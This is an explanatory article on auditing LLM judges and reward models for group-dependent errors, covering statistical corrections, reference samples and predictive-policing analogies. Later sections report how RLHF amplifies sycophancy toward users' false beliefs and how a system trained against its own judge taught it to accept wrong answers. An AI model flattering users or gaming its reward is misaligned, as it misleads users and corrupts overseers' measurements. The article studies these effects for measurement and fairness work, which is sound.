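| Group B | Bad replies | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both mark bad | Only one marks bad | Neither marks bad |
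|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True situation | 30% | 75% | 95% | 17% | 18% | 65% |
| Inferred situation | 20% | 90% | 90% | 17% | 18% | 65% |

The method would estimate that group B gets a third fewer bad replies than group A, when the only difference is that the instruments are less likely to detect bad replies in group B.

With three instruments, an auditor can fit each group separately and let the instruments' accuracy differ between groups. This requires the instruments' errors to be unrelated within each group, so the third instrument is useful only if it fails for different reasons from the other two.

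### Asking one model many times

Asking the same model again would be a much cheaper way to get the extra judgments. Its answers vary between runs, so ten runs can look like ten instruments. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested repeated runs with seven open models. Each model judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions agreed with reference answers, and did so ten times with each of three versions of the prompt, for a total of 52,500 judgments.

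Asking the same model to judge an answer repeatedly added little information. On the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two judgments of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models, even after the researchers separated right answers from wrong ones. By the formula for effective votes, ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even for the model with the least correlated judgments, no number of repeats would be worth two independent judgments.

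An ordinary latent class model wrongly treats this consistency as accuracy. If a model accepts some answers ten times out of ten and rejects others ten times out of ten, the obvious explanation, assuming its errors are independent, is that it almost never errs. Zhang and Martinez compared the estimates with human labels in 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The latent class model underestimated the total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) in all 42, usually by a wide margin. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from the labels.

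Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives each answer its own probability of acceptance. Two wrong answers can then have acceptance rates of 5% and 95%, and repeated judgments of either one will mostly agree. The model adds an unknown, the correlation between repeated judgments. It generally needs at least five judgments per answer, because with four, two different sets of error rates can produce the same data.

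On the balanced dataset, the new intervals contained the value from the human labels about 90% of the time. But the intervals for the false acceptance rate were 53 percentage points wide on average, too wide for most comparisons between groups. The method also assumes that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. On the harder dataset, some models didn't do this when they had no reference answer, and the method then ranked answers worse than chance.

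Other statistics that need no labels can mislead in a similar way. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers for which the correct verdict on each point of a ten-point checklist was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts, which contained errors, and the correct ones. In simulations with a fixed error rate of about 5%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. If an auditor compared this coefficient between two groups, the judge could seem less reliable for one group just because the replies to it varied less in quality.

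### When every instrument has the same bias

Latent class models define the truth as whatever best explains the instruments' answers. If all the instruments have the same bias, the estimated truth will contain it too. Suppose that 20% of the replies to each of two groups are bad, and that three judges reject these and the same further 10% of replies to group B, which are good but written in a dialect. The model will tend to conclude that about 30% of group B's replies are bad and that the judges are accurate. Adding a fourth judge with the same bias would make the wrong estimate look more reliable.

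Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how much a shared bias distorts an audit of improvement. They consider a developer who uses one judge to choose among new versions of a system and another grader to audit the result. Write b for the development judge's systematic bias toward a particular version, such as extra points for length. Then

development score = true quality + b + noise,

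audit score = true quality + λ × b + other errors.

The coefficient λ measures how strongly the audit shares the development judge's bias. It is 0 if the audit's errors are unrelated to that bias, and 1 if the audit uses the same judge in the same way. If the audit's other errors average zero for every version that the developer might choose, then on average

audited improvement − true improvement = λ × growth in b.

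Suppose true quality rises by 1 point out of 100 while b grows by 6. The development score then rises by 7 points. An audit with λ = 0.5 shows a 4-point improvement, of which 3 points come from the shared bias.

The same calculation applies to each group separately. If b grows by 6 points for replies to group A and by 2 for replies to group B, an audit with λ = 0.5 overstates the improvement by 3 points in A and 1 in B, so A would appear to have gained 2 points more than B even if both had improved equally.

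Knowing that two judges come from different companies is not enough for an auditor to infer λ. Chen and colleagues cite a system that trained against its own judge. The judge learned to accept certain wrong answers, and judges from other model families accepted them too. To measure λ, an auditor needs a third instrument whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program's tests, an expert panel or a fixed set of labeled cases.

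When there is no such grader, the auditor can try a range of values, as with hidden reoffending in the analysis of COMPAS. Ignoring noise, the two equations give

true improvement = (audited improvement − λ × development improvement) / (1 − λ).

If the audit shows a gain of 4 points and the development judge shows 7, the true gain is 4 points when λ is 0, 3 when λ is 0.25, 1 when λ is 0.5, and zero when λ is 4/7 (about 0.57). The auditor can then ask whether the two graders could plausibly share that much of the bias.

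### Measuring several qualities in several ways

Psychologists also look for shared errors by measuring more than one trait with each instrument. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, a table of correlations in which every method measures every trait. If the methods work, measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree well, and better than measurements of different traits, even those made with the same method.

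Suppose that raters and a language-model judge each score 500 replies for accuracy and politeness. The table gives two possible sets of correlations.

| Pair of scores | Scores follow the trait | Scores follow the method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: raters and judge | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Politeness: raters and judge | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy and politeness, both from raters | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy and politeness, both from the judge | 0.25 | 0.75 |
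| Accuracy from raters, politeness from the judge | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Politeness from raters, accuracy from the judge | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In the right-hand column, the judge's two scores correlate with each other far more strongly than either does with the raters' scores. Whichever trait it is asked to score, the judge may be responding to something else, such as length. An auditor who had collected only accuracy scores would see a correlation of 0.35 and couldn't tell whether the judge was noisy or measuring the wrong thing.

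In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks, which they ran on 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. They dropped eight benchmarks that had formatting problems or barely separated the models.

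For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as the concept being measured. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted similarity. Similarly, scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed better than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks.

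These results are less conclusive than a full matrix would be, because existing benchmarks do not pair every concept with every format. Weak agreement may also mean that "bias" covers several different things, and differences in overall ability between models can make unrelated benchmarks agree. A bias that raters and judges share, such as a preference for long replies, would not show up in the matrix, because it raises the agreement between methods.

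Even so, the approach can expose an instrument that measures the wrong thing. BBQ is a benchmark that tests whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. One question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly and overlooks the option "Not answerable". Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Higher BBQ accuracy may therefore mostly reflect better reasoning, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

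## How can a small trusted sample correct errors that differ by group?

Latent class models give wrong estimates when the instruments share a bias. An auditor who can get better labels for a few hundred cases, called a *reference sample*, can measure a judge's accuracy directly. The judge grades the same cases, so the auditor can see how it errs and correct its verdicts on all the others. To compare groups, the auditor needs a separate correction for each one.

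### Reversing known error rates

Suppose a judge marks replies as bad or acceptable. Once a reference sample has supplied estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the auditor can rearrange the earlier formula for the recorded rate to find the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 marks 60% of replies as bad, the corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%.

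The corrected rate has three sources of uncertainty: the observed rate, the sensitivity and the specificity all come from limited samples. Write p for the observed rate, π for the corrected rate and n for the number of replies the judge graded. The reference sample contains m₁ bad replies and m₀ acceptable ones. Then

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

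A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this in each direction, although Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples. With 10,000 graded replies and 100 reference labels of each kind, the margin of error on the corrected 50% is about 9 percentage points. Grading more replies would hardly reduce it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the reference sample.

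When a judge does little better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates. Very small samples can also produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended titles were in a catalog. For one catalog, the specificity estimate used three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

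### One correction for two groups

Suppose half of the replies to each of two groups are bad. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 in both groups, but its specificity is 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B. An auditor who pools equal numbers of reference labels from the two groups will estimate a specificity of 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of bad replies | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
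| Judge's reported rate | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 43% | 57% | 14 points |
| Corrected separately | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The pooled correction widens the false gap from 10 points to 14. It subtracts 0.2 from both reported rates, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides both by 0.7, which widens it. The gap would widen more with a less accurate judge.

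*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem when one set of error rates is used to compare two models. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 1.53 for Qwen 2.5's, where guessing would give 1. In this case study, applying the same correction to both models put the wrong one ahead, with high apparent confidence.

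A judge can score well overall and still have error rates that differ by group. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, used six kinds of prompt to ask six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and had an automatic scorer flag unsupported claims. The scorer had an overall F1, a common summary of accuracy, of 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompts. With only 48 replies per prompt, some of that range may be due to chance.

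In a larger check on 300 matched cases, the scorer measured 9.3 points more unsupported claims when the user sounded certain than when the user neutrally asked the model to reconsider. The reference labels put the difference at 2.3 points, and the true difference could be zero.

### Adding back the average error

Another method needs no sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the judge's average over all cases and adds the average error found in the reference sample:

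estimate = average judge score (all cases) + average of (trusted label − judge score) (reference sample).

The judge's figure for group B is 60%, and a random reference sample would show that this is 10 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 50%. The same formula works for numerical scores, such as ratings out of ten. If the reference sample is random, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes it less precise.

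Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians already had this formula. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published it in 1976 as the difference estimator. PPI++, a later refinement of PPI, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ, which is near 1 for a good judge and near 0 for a useless one. PPI++ also matches an older survey method, the generalized regression estimator.

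The older literature has something to teach here, because survey statisticians routinely make separate estimates for subgroups. Mozer finds this advice largely absent from work on prediction-powered inference, which presents the correction as a single number for the whole sample. In the example, a pooled reference sample would show an average error of 5 points, and subtracting 5 from both groups gives 45% and 55%. The gap is still 10 points, exactly as if the auditor had made no correction. In general,

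bias in the gap = judge's average error in B − judge's average error in A.

This formula does not depend on the size of the reference sample, so even ten thousand pooled labels would give a very precise but biased estimate of the gap. Estimating the average error separately in each group removes the bias.

An unrepresentative reference sample also affects the two methods differently. Suppose that only 25% of the reference replies from group B are bad, instead of 50%. The judge marks 45% of them as bad, which is 20 points too many, so the difference estimator lowers the reported 60% to 40%. The sensitivity-specificity correction still gives 50%, because it does not depend on how many of the reference replies are bad. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, this correction was the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased under such a shift.

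Pooling the trusted sample across groups can be harmless when correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity, but not when subtracting its average error. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 in both groups, and 20% of group A's replies and 50% of group B's are bad. The judge then flags 42% of A's replies and 60% of B's, a gap of 18 points. Correcting with the pooled sensitivity and specificity recovers the true gap of 30 points. Subtracting the pooled average error shifts both figures by the same amount, so the gap stays at 18.

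But sensitivity and specificity can also change if the reference sample contains unusually hard cases. On a sample that Crayton filled with difficult replies, the scorer's F1 was 0.669 instead of 0.916. Sampling randomly within each group avoids both problems.

### How many labels does each group need?

The table shows roughly how many reference labels per group an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% significance level. The figures are for the judge in the example and assume random samples, separate corrections, true rates near 50% and a very large number of graded replies.

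| True gap | Sensitivity-specificity correction | Difference estimator | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 110 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 points | 440 | 230 | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,750 | 910 | 1,570 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many labels. The table also shows that the sensitivity-specificity correction can be worse than ignoring the judge and comparing the human labels directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from the human labels alone.

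The difference estimator does better here, and Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found a tuned version of this estimator more efficient. An auditor who can draw a random sample from each group should therefore usually prefer the difference estimator.

A small set of human labels can give more accurate estimates if the judge reports a probability instead of a yes or no. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared the two in nine combinations of model and dataset, using human labels to correct both. With a prediction-powered correction, the probabilities reduced the error of the final estimates by 3% to 21%.

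Proving that the judge's error rates differ between groups takes even more labels. Crayton calculates that detecting a difference between false positive rates of 20% and 30% requires 292 truly negative cases in each condition. If half of the replies are acceptable, that means labeling nearly 600 per group. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, reports the smallest effect each comparison could detect, so that nobody mistakes a failure to find a difference in a small sample for evidence of equal treatment. An auditor can correct each group separately without first proving that the errors differ, but if they don't differ, correcting separately makes the interval wider than necessary.

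Correcting each group separately can make estimates much less precise. Crayton tried a separate correction with 48 labels per prompt and estimated a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −15 to +20.

Small groups need oversampling. Suppose group B makes up 5% of users and the auditor labels 460 replies chosen at random from all users. Only about 23 will come from B, and the smallest gap the auditor can reliably detect with the difference estimator is about 26 points. Labeling 230 replies from each group instead lowers the smallest detectable gap to 10 points without adding labels. To estimate an overall rate from such a sample, the auditor weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, much as the police records were weighted by their reporting rates.

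Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling, assigns more labels to groups where the judge's errors vary more. In the example, it would put 58% of the labels in group B, but this would reduce the total number of labels needed by only 2% or 3%. Most of the benefit comes from giving the small group enough labels.

In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) used software to direct labeling toward groups where it predicted larger errors. When the budget was 200 ratings of how polite emails were, raters over 50 supplied about 12, compared with the 9 expected under random sampling. The average error of the estimate for that group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points, but the average error across the three age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points. Twelve labels is still very few, since an equal split would have given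 each age group about 67.

### Do judges match some raters better than others?

For questions such as whether a comment is offensive, the trusted label depends on who supplies it. A judge may agree more with one group of raters than with another, even on the same texts.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with those of different groups of people. The models generally matched white and college-educated raters best. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between white and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions. The smaller gap equals moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale. It shrinks when each group has the same number of raters, so part of it reflects uneven samples.

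Telling a judge to answer as a member of a particular group tended to move its ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. Such instructions therefore cannot replace labels from members of those groups.

Mehrotra and colleagues found mixed evidence. When GPT-5.2 rated offensiveness without examples, its estimate of the average rating was off by 28 percentage points for raters over 50 and by 14 for those under 35. But they also tested another model, gpt-oss-120b, on three datasets about irony, sarcasm and hate speech, and found no clear differences in error between groups of raters. With 21 tests, about one should fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so they required each to fall below 0.05/21, or about 0.002. None did. (Their table actually lists 24 tests, but the smallest p-value is 0.031, so the count makes no difference.)

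This does not show that the judge served every group equally well. In the sarcasm data, it disagreed with 38% of the ratings by Black raters and 28% of those by white raters. With only 117 ratings from Black raters, a rough calculation suggests that the true difference would have needed to be about 18 points to have an 80% chance of passing the strict threshold. A group may also have a higher error rate because its members disagree more with one another, since a judge that gives a single answer cannot match them all.

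*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge could replace a human rater. It replaces one of three human labels on each item with the judge's label and checks that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. On DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings, four judges passed when the test pooled all raters, but only one passed in all 13 groups of raters. Some of those failures may be due to small samples, because the test passes a judge only when there is enough evidence in its favor.

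### Error rates from another system

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system it grades saves on expensive reference labels, but it assumes the rates are the same for each system. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The reference sample came from comparisons involving AI reviewers, but the researchers also applied its error rates to comparisons between two humans. They call the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

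*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows how a judge's accuracy can differ between agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, and the judge reads the transcript to decide whether it succeeded. Even if the judge never learns which agent it is grading, its accuracy may depend on the transcript's length or the type of task, and agents produce different transcripts. In an earlier analysis that the paper cites, three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of transcripts but only 18% to 48% in the longest third, although length itself may not be the cause.

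Let Se₀ and Sp₀ be the error rates from the reference sample, and Se and Sp the judge's actual rates for the agent in question, whose true success rate is π. Then, with large samples,

bias = [π(Se − Se₀) + (1 − π)(Sp₀ − Sp)] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1).

The same formula gives the earlier error from pooling the groups. For group B, the error is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) / 0.7, or about 7 percentage points, which is why the pooled correction gave 57% instead of 50%.

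In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's score with the same error rates. The largest bias was 24.5 points, the 95% intervals contained the true success rate less than 2% of the time, and the correction never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. When humans instead labeled a random sample of each agent's transcripts, the bias stayed below 0.3 points and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

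An alternative is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of transcript, but this takes many labels. The researchers defined 48 kinds by length, task and tool use. Even with 4,800 reference labels, the average error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 for a random audit of 12% of the agent's transcripts. So an auditor with a limited budget should use it to label transcripts from the system under audit rather than to profile the judge in detail.

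### When the trusted labels are wrong

All of these corrections replace the judge's errors with those of the reference sample. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human evaluation as the truth. In Crayton's study, the reference raters were themselves language models. Two of them agreed on 94 of 96 replies, but their agreement could partly reflect shared mistakes.

Suppose half of the replies to each group are bad, and the human raters in the reference sample are always right about group A. In group B they recognize every bad reply but also mark 10% of the good ones as bad, perhaps because they dislike the dialect. They find 50% of replies bad in A and 55% in B. Correcting the judge separately in each group, by either method, brings its figures to 50% and 55%. More labels from the same raters only narrow the interval around this false 5-point gap. Correcting the Seattle delinquency survey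 with police records had the same weakness.

A more expensive measurement, such as running a program's tests or asking a panel from group B, can check part of the reference sample. If no better measurement is available, Mozer's formula still gives the amount of error that would matter, applied now to the raters instead of the judge. For example, a corrected gap of 5 points between the groups disappears if the raters' average error is 5 points higher in one group than the other.

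## How does training change the errors an audit measured?

An audit measures the errors a judge or reward model makes on the replies in a reference sample. Training then moves the chatbot toward replies that the reward model scores highly, including some that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. An error that was rare during the audit can therefore become common, even if the reward model stays the same.

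Police departments ran into a similar problem when they began using crime records to decide where to send officers, because where officers go affects which crimes they record.

### Forecasting drug crime in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug crime records in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users live. The estimate combined the National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in the mostly nonwhite, low-income neighborhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard as in other areas.

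Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives the formula. The algorithm divides the city into small squares and predicts each square's crime rate as

predicted rate = usual rate + Σ θω e^(−ω × time since crime),

where the sum runs over the crimes already recorded in that square. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by an amount that fades with time. The constant θ sets the size of the increase and ω sets how fast it fades. The formula contains nothing about race.

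They ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it would have flagged for extra patrols. Black residents would have been in flagged squares at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups.

In a second simulation, they assumed that extra patrols led police to find 20% more crime in the flagged squares, and they added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted rate in flagged squares and the rate in the rest of the city then kept growing. In that scenario, an auditor who compared the records with the survey in January would have underestimated how misleading the records were by December.

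### Objections to the Oakland study

Lum and Isaac's study did not use any of PredPol's actual predictions, as The Markup (2021) notes. PredPol told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing*, that it did not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, Lum and Isaac reply that they chose drug crime because health surveys provide a separate measurement, which is harder to find for property or violent crime. This is a good reason to study drug records, but it does not show that forecasts of burglary would have the same bias.

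Another objection is that people do not always use drugs at home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the human rights research group where Lum worked, replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. This reply is incomplete because police mostly find drugs that people carry or buy in public, as the marijuana figures suggested. But the feedback simulation does not depend on where drug users live. The extra crimes that patrols found would have made even initially accurate records less accurate.

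Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler point out that most forecasting systems use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary (*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, 2018). Any feedback would then favor places where people call the police. HRDAG replies, correctly, that public reporting is uneven too. But drug records differ from surveys far more than robbery records do, so the Oakland figures are a poor guide to the size of the problem for other crimes.

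Brantingham and Mohler, who helped found PredPol, also had evidence from a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol, and chance determined whether the algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. But the analysts also relied on police data, so both methods could have sent officers to the wrong places. The researchers acknowledge that the trial cannot show whether the arrests were biased.

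Isaac adds that a nonsignificant difference does not establish equal treatment. He also found that about 35% to 41% of arrests in these divisions were for minor offenses such as loitering or drug possession, while the algorithm targeted burglary and car crime. The trial is evidence that the algorithm was not much worse than the analysts, but the trial used no crime data from outside the police.

### When more information makes predictions worse

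Training can worsen a proxy's errors without any feedback. Giving a model more information can have this effect, although developers usually assume it can only help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a person's neighborhood to a risk tool can improve its predictions of arrest while worsening its predictions of criminal behavior.

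Their causal diagram has five quantities: how heavily police patrol a person's neighborhood (Z), the person's behavior in an earlier and a later period (B₀ and B₁), and the person's arrests in the same two periods (A₀ and A₁). Behavior leads to arrests, and so does heavier policing. Neighborhood may also affect behavior. If every quantity has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the equations are

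B₀ = bZ + U₀, B₁ = bZ + U₁,

A₀ = aZ + cB₀ + noise, A₁ = aZ + cB₁ + noise.

U₀ and U₁ are the parts of behavior that neighborhood does not explain. They are correlated, with covariance d, because people who offended before are more likely to offend again.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, and the neighborhood has no effect on behavior (b = 0). The person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offenses, because it takes fewer offenses there to build up the same record. That person is therefore less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests learns to give that person a higher score.

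An appendix to the 2023 preprint derives two covariances among people with the same past arrests, assuming b = 0. The covariance between neighborhood and later behavior is −a × c × d, while the covariance between neighborhood and later arrests is positive. If a, c and d are all 0.4, these are −0.06 and 0.31. Adding neighborhood to the model then lowers its average squared error by 12% for arrests but raises it by 17% for behavior, where the larger model does worse than guessing that everyone is average.

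The general rule is to leave out a predictor if its correlations with the proxy and the target have opposite signs when the other predictors are held fixed. If the predictor enters the model linearly, leaving it out guarantees a lower squared error on the target. Including a predictor can also increase that error when the signs match. In the example, the correlation between neighborhood and behavior turns positive when b is about 0.09, but leaving neighborhood out is still better until b reaches about 0.38. But if the proxy differs from the target only by independent random error, extra information generally helps.

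Arrest data reveal only one of the two correlations. The other requires some knowledge of the target, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the target for a small subset of people, even one too small to train a model.

They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues, which includes both illness and cost. Both of their models predicted cost, one from 150 predictors and the other from only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past costs. The smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year, regardless of the size of the care program. It also selected more Black patients.

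A reward model's input is the whole conversation, including any opinions the user expresses. If those opinions influence raters, the reward model can learn that influence, which is harder for a developer to remove than a column of neighborhood data.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* follows this kind of influence from the raters to the trained chatbot. It considers prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, so that a reply can either agree with the user or correct the mistake. The comparisons that matter are mixed pairs, which contain one reply of each kind. The paper's bias statistic is

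B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)] over mixed pairs,

where P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. If P is 50% for every pair, B is 0, and if P is 55%, B is 0.20. When raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, a perfectly fitted reward model gives agreeing replies a higher average score exactly when B is positive.

Training then acts on that difference in scores. In the idealized version that theorists use,

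new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(s × score),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and s is the strength of training. In the simplest case, P is the same for every mixed pair, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by [P / (1 − P)]^s. The table shows what happens to a chatbot that agreed with 30% of false beliefs before training.

| Raters who prefer the agreeing reply | Agreement after training, s = 1 | s = 5 | s = 10 |
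|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

If raters prefer agreement 55% of the time on prompts from one group of users and 50% on prompts from another, an audit of the labels would find a gap of 5 percentage points. With s = 10, the trained chatbot would agree with 76% of the first group's false beliefs and 30% of the second's, a gap of 46 points.

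Counting how often raters prefer agreement can wrongly predict whether training will make the chatbot agree more or less. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time against nine-tenths of the correcting replies, but only 1% of the time against the remaining tenth, which are excellent. They prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs overall, yet B is −0.09, and weak training would make the chatbot agree less. An auditor should therefore calculate B itself, separately for each group.

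Even B does not settle what strong training will do, because the result then depends more on the highest-scoring replies than on averages. A few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase agreement although the average favors correction. B also needs a margin for error when the Bradley-Terry model fits poorly. If the reward model's predicted probabilities are off by an average of ε on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then agreeing replies are sure to get a higher average score if

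B > ε / [δ(1 − δ)].

With an average error of 1 percentage point and probabilities between 10% and 90%, B would have to exceed 0.11, which corresponds to raters preferring agreement about 53% of the time.

To see how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then generated new replies and kept the one with the highest score, which imitates training without changing the chatbot. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on the prompts where the reward model favored it and reduced agreement on the rest, which were the majority.

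The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreeing replies that would keep training from increasing agreement. In the simple case with P = 55%, this penalty is 0.20 points, which cancels the raters' preference. The researchers did not test it in training. Applying it requires software that can detect agreement, and a chatbot trained with the penalty may learn to agree in ways the software misses.

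### When a fix creates another bias

A penalty can reduce the bias it targets and increase a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to earn high scores from a public reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (pieces of words) in a reply. They repeated the training four times at each setting.

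| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of reply | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have approved the penalty. Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up space and reward models tend to favor confident replies. The experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter replies may also leave less room to work out an answer.

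Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method for removing length bias from a reward model after it has been trained. Across five reward models, the method cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled replies to all prompts. But among replies to the same prompt, four of the five models now favored shorter replies, and in three of those four the new bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had favored longer or shorter replies. The pooled figure was misleading because training compares replies to the same prompt.

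### What a fixed audit set cannot show

Many developers test a correction on a fixed set of replies, such as those in RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish a helpful correction from a harmful one, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every reply.

Suppose a reward model gives long replies a bonus of 3 points and overconfident replies another 3, and a developer removes the length bonus.

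| Kind of reply | True quality | Old score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful, with padding | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Short and careful | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Short and overconfident | 0 | 3 | 3 |

One chatbot starts with 50% long replies, 50% short, careful ones, and no overconfident ones. With s = 1, training on the old scores gives it an average quality of 1.12, and training on the corrected scores gives it 1.73. Another chatbot starts with 50% long replies, 10% short, careful ones, and 40% overconfident ones. Its average quality is 0.80 after training on the old scores but only 0.28 after training on the corrected scores, which makes 79% of its replies overconfident. The audit set and its scores are the same in both cases, so an auditor could see that the confidence bonus remains, but not how much it will affect quality after training.

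The same chatbot may resemble the first case with one group of users and the second with another. A correction could then improve replies to one group and make replies to the other much worse.

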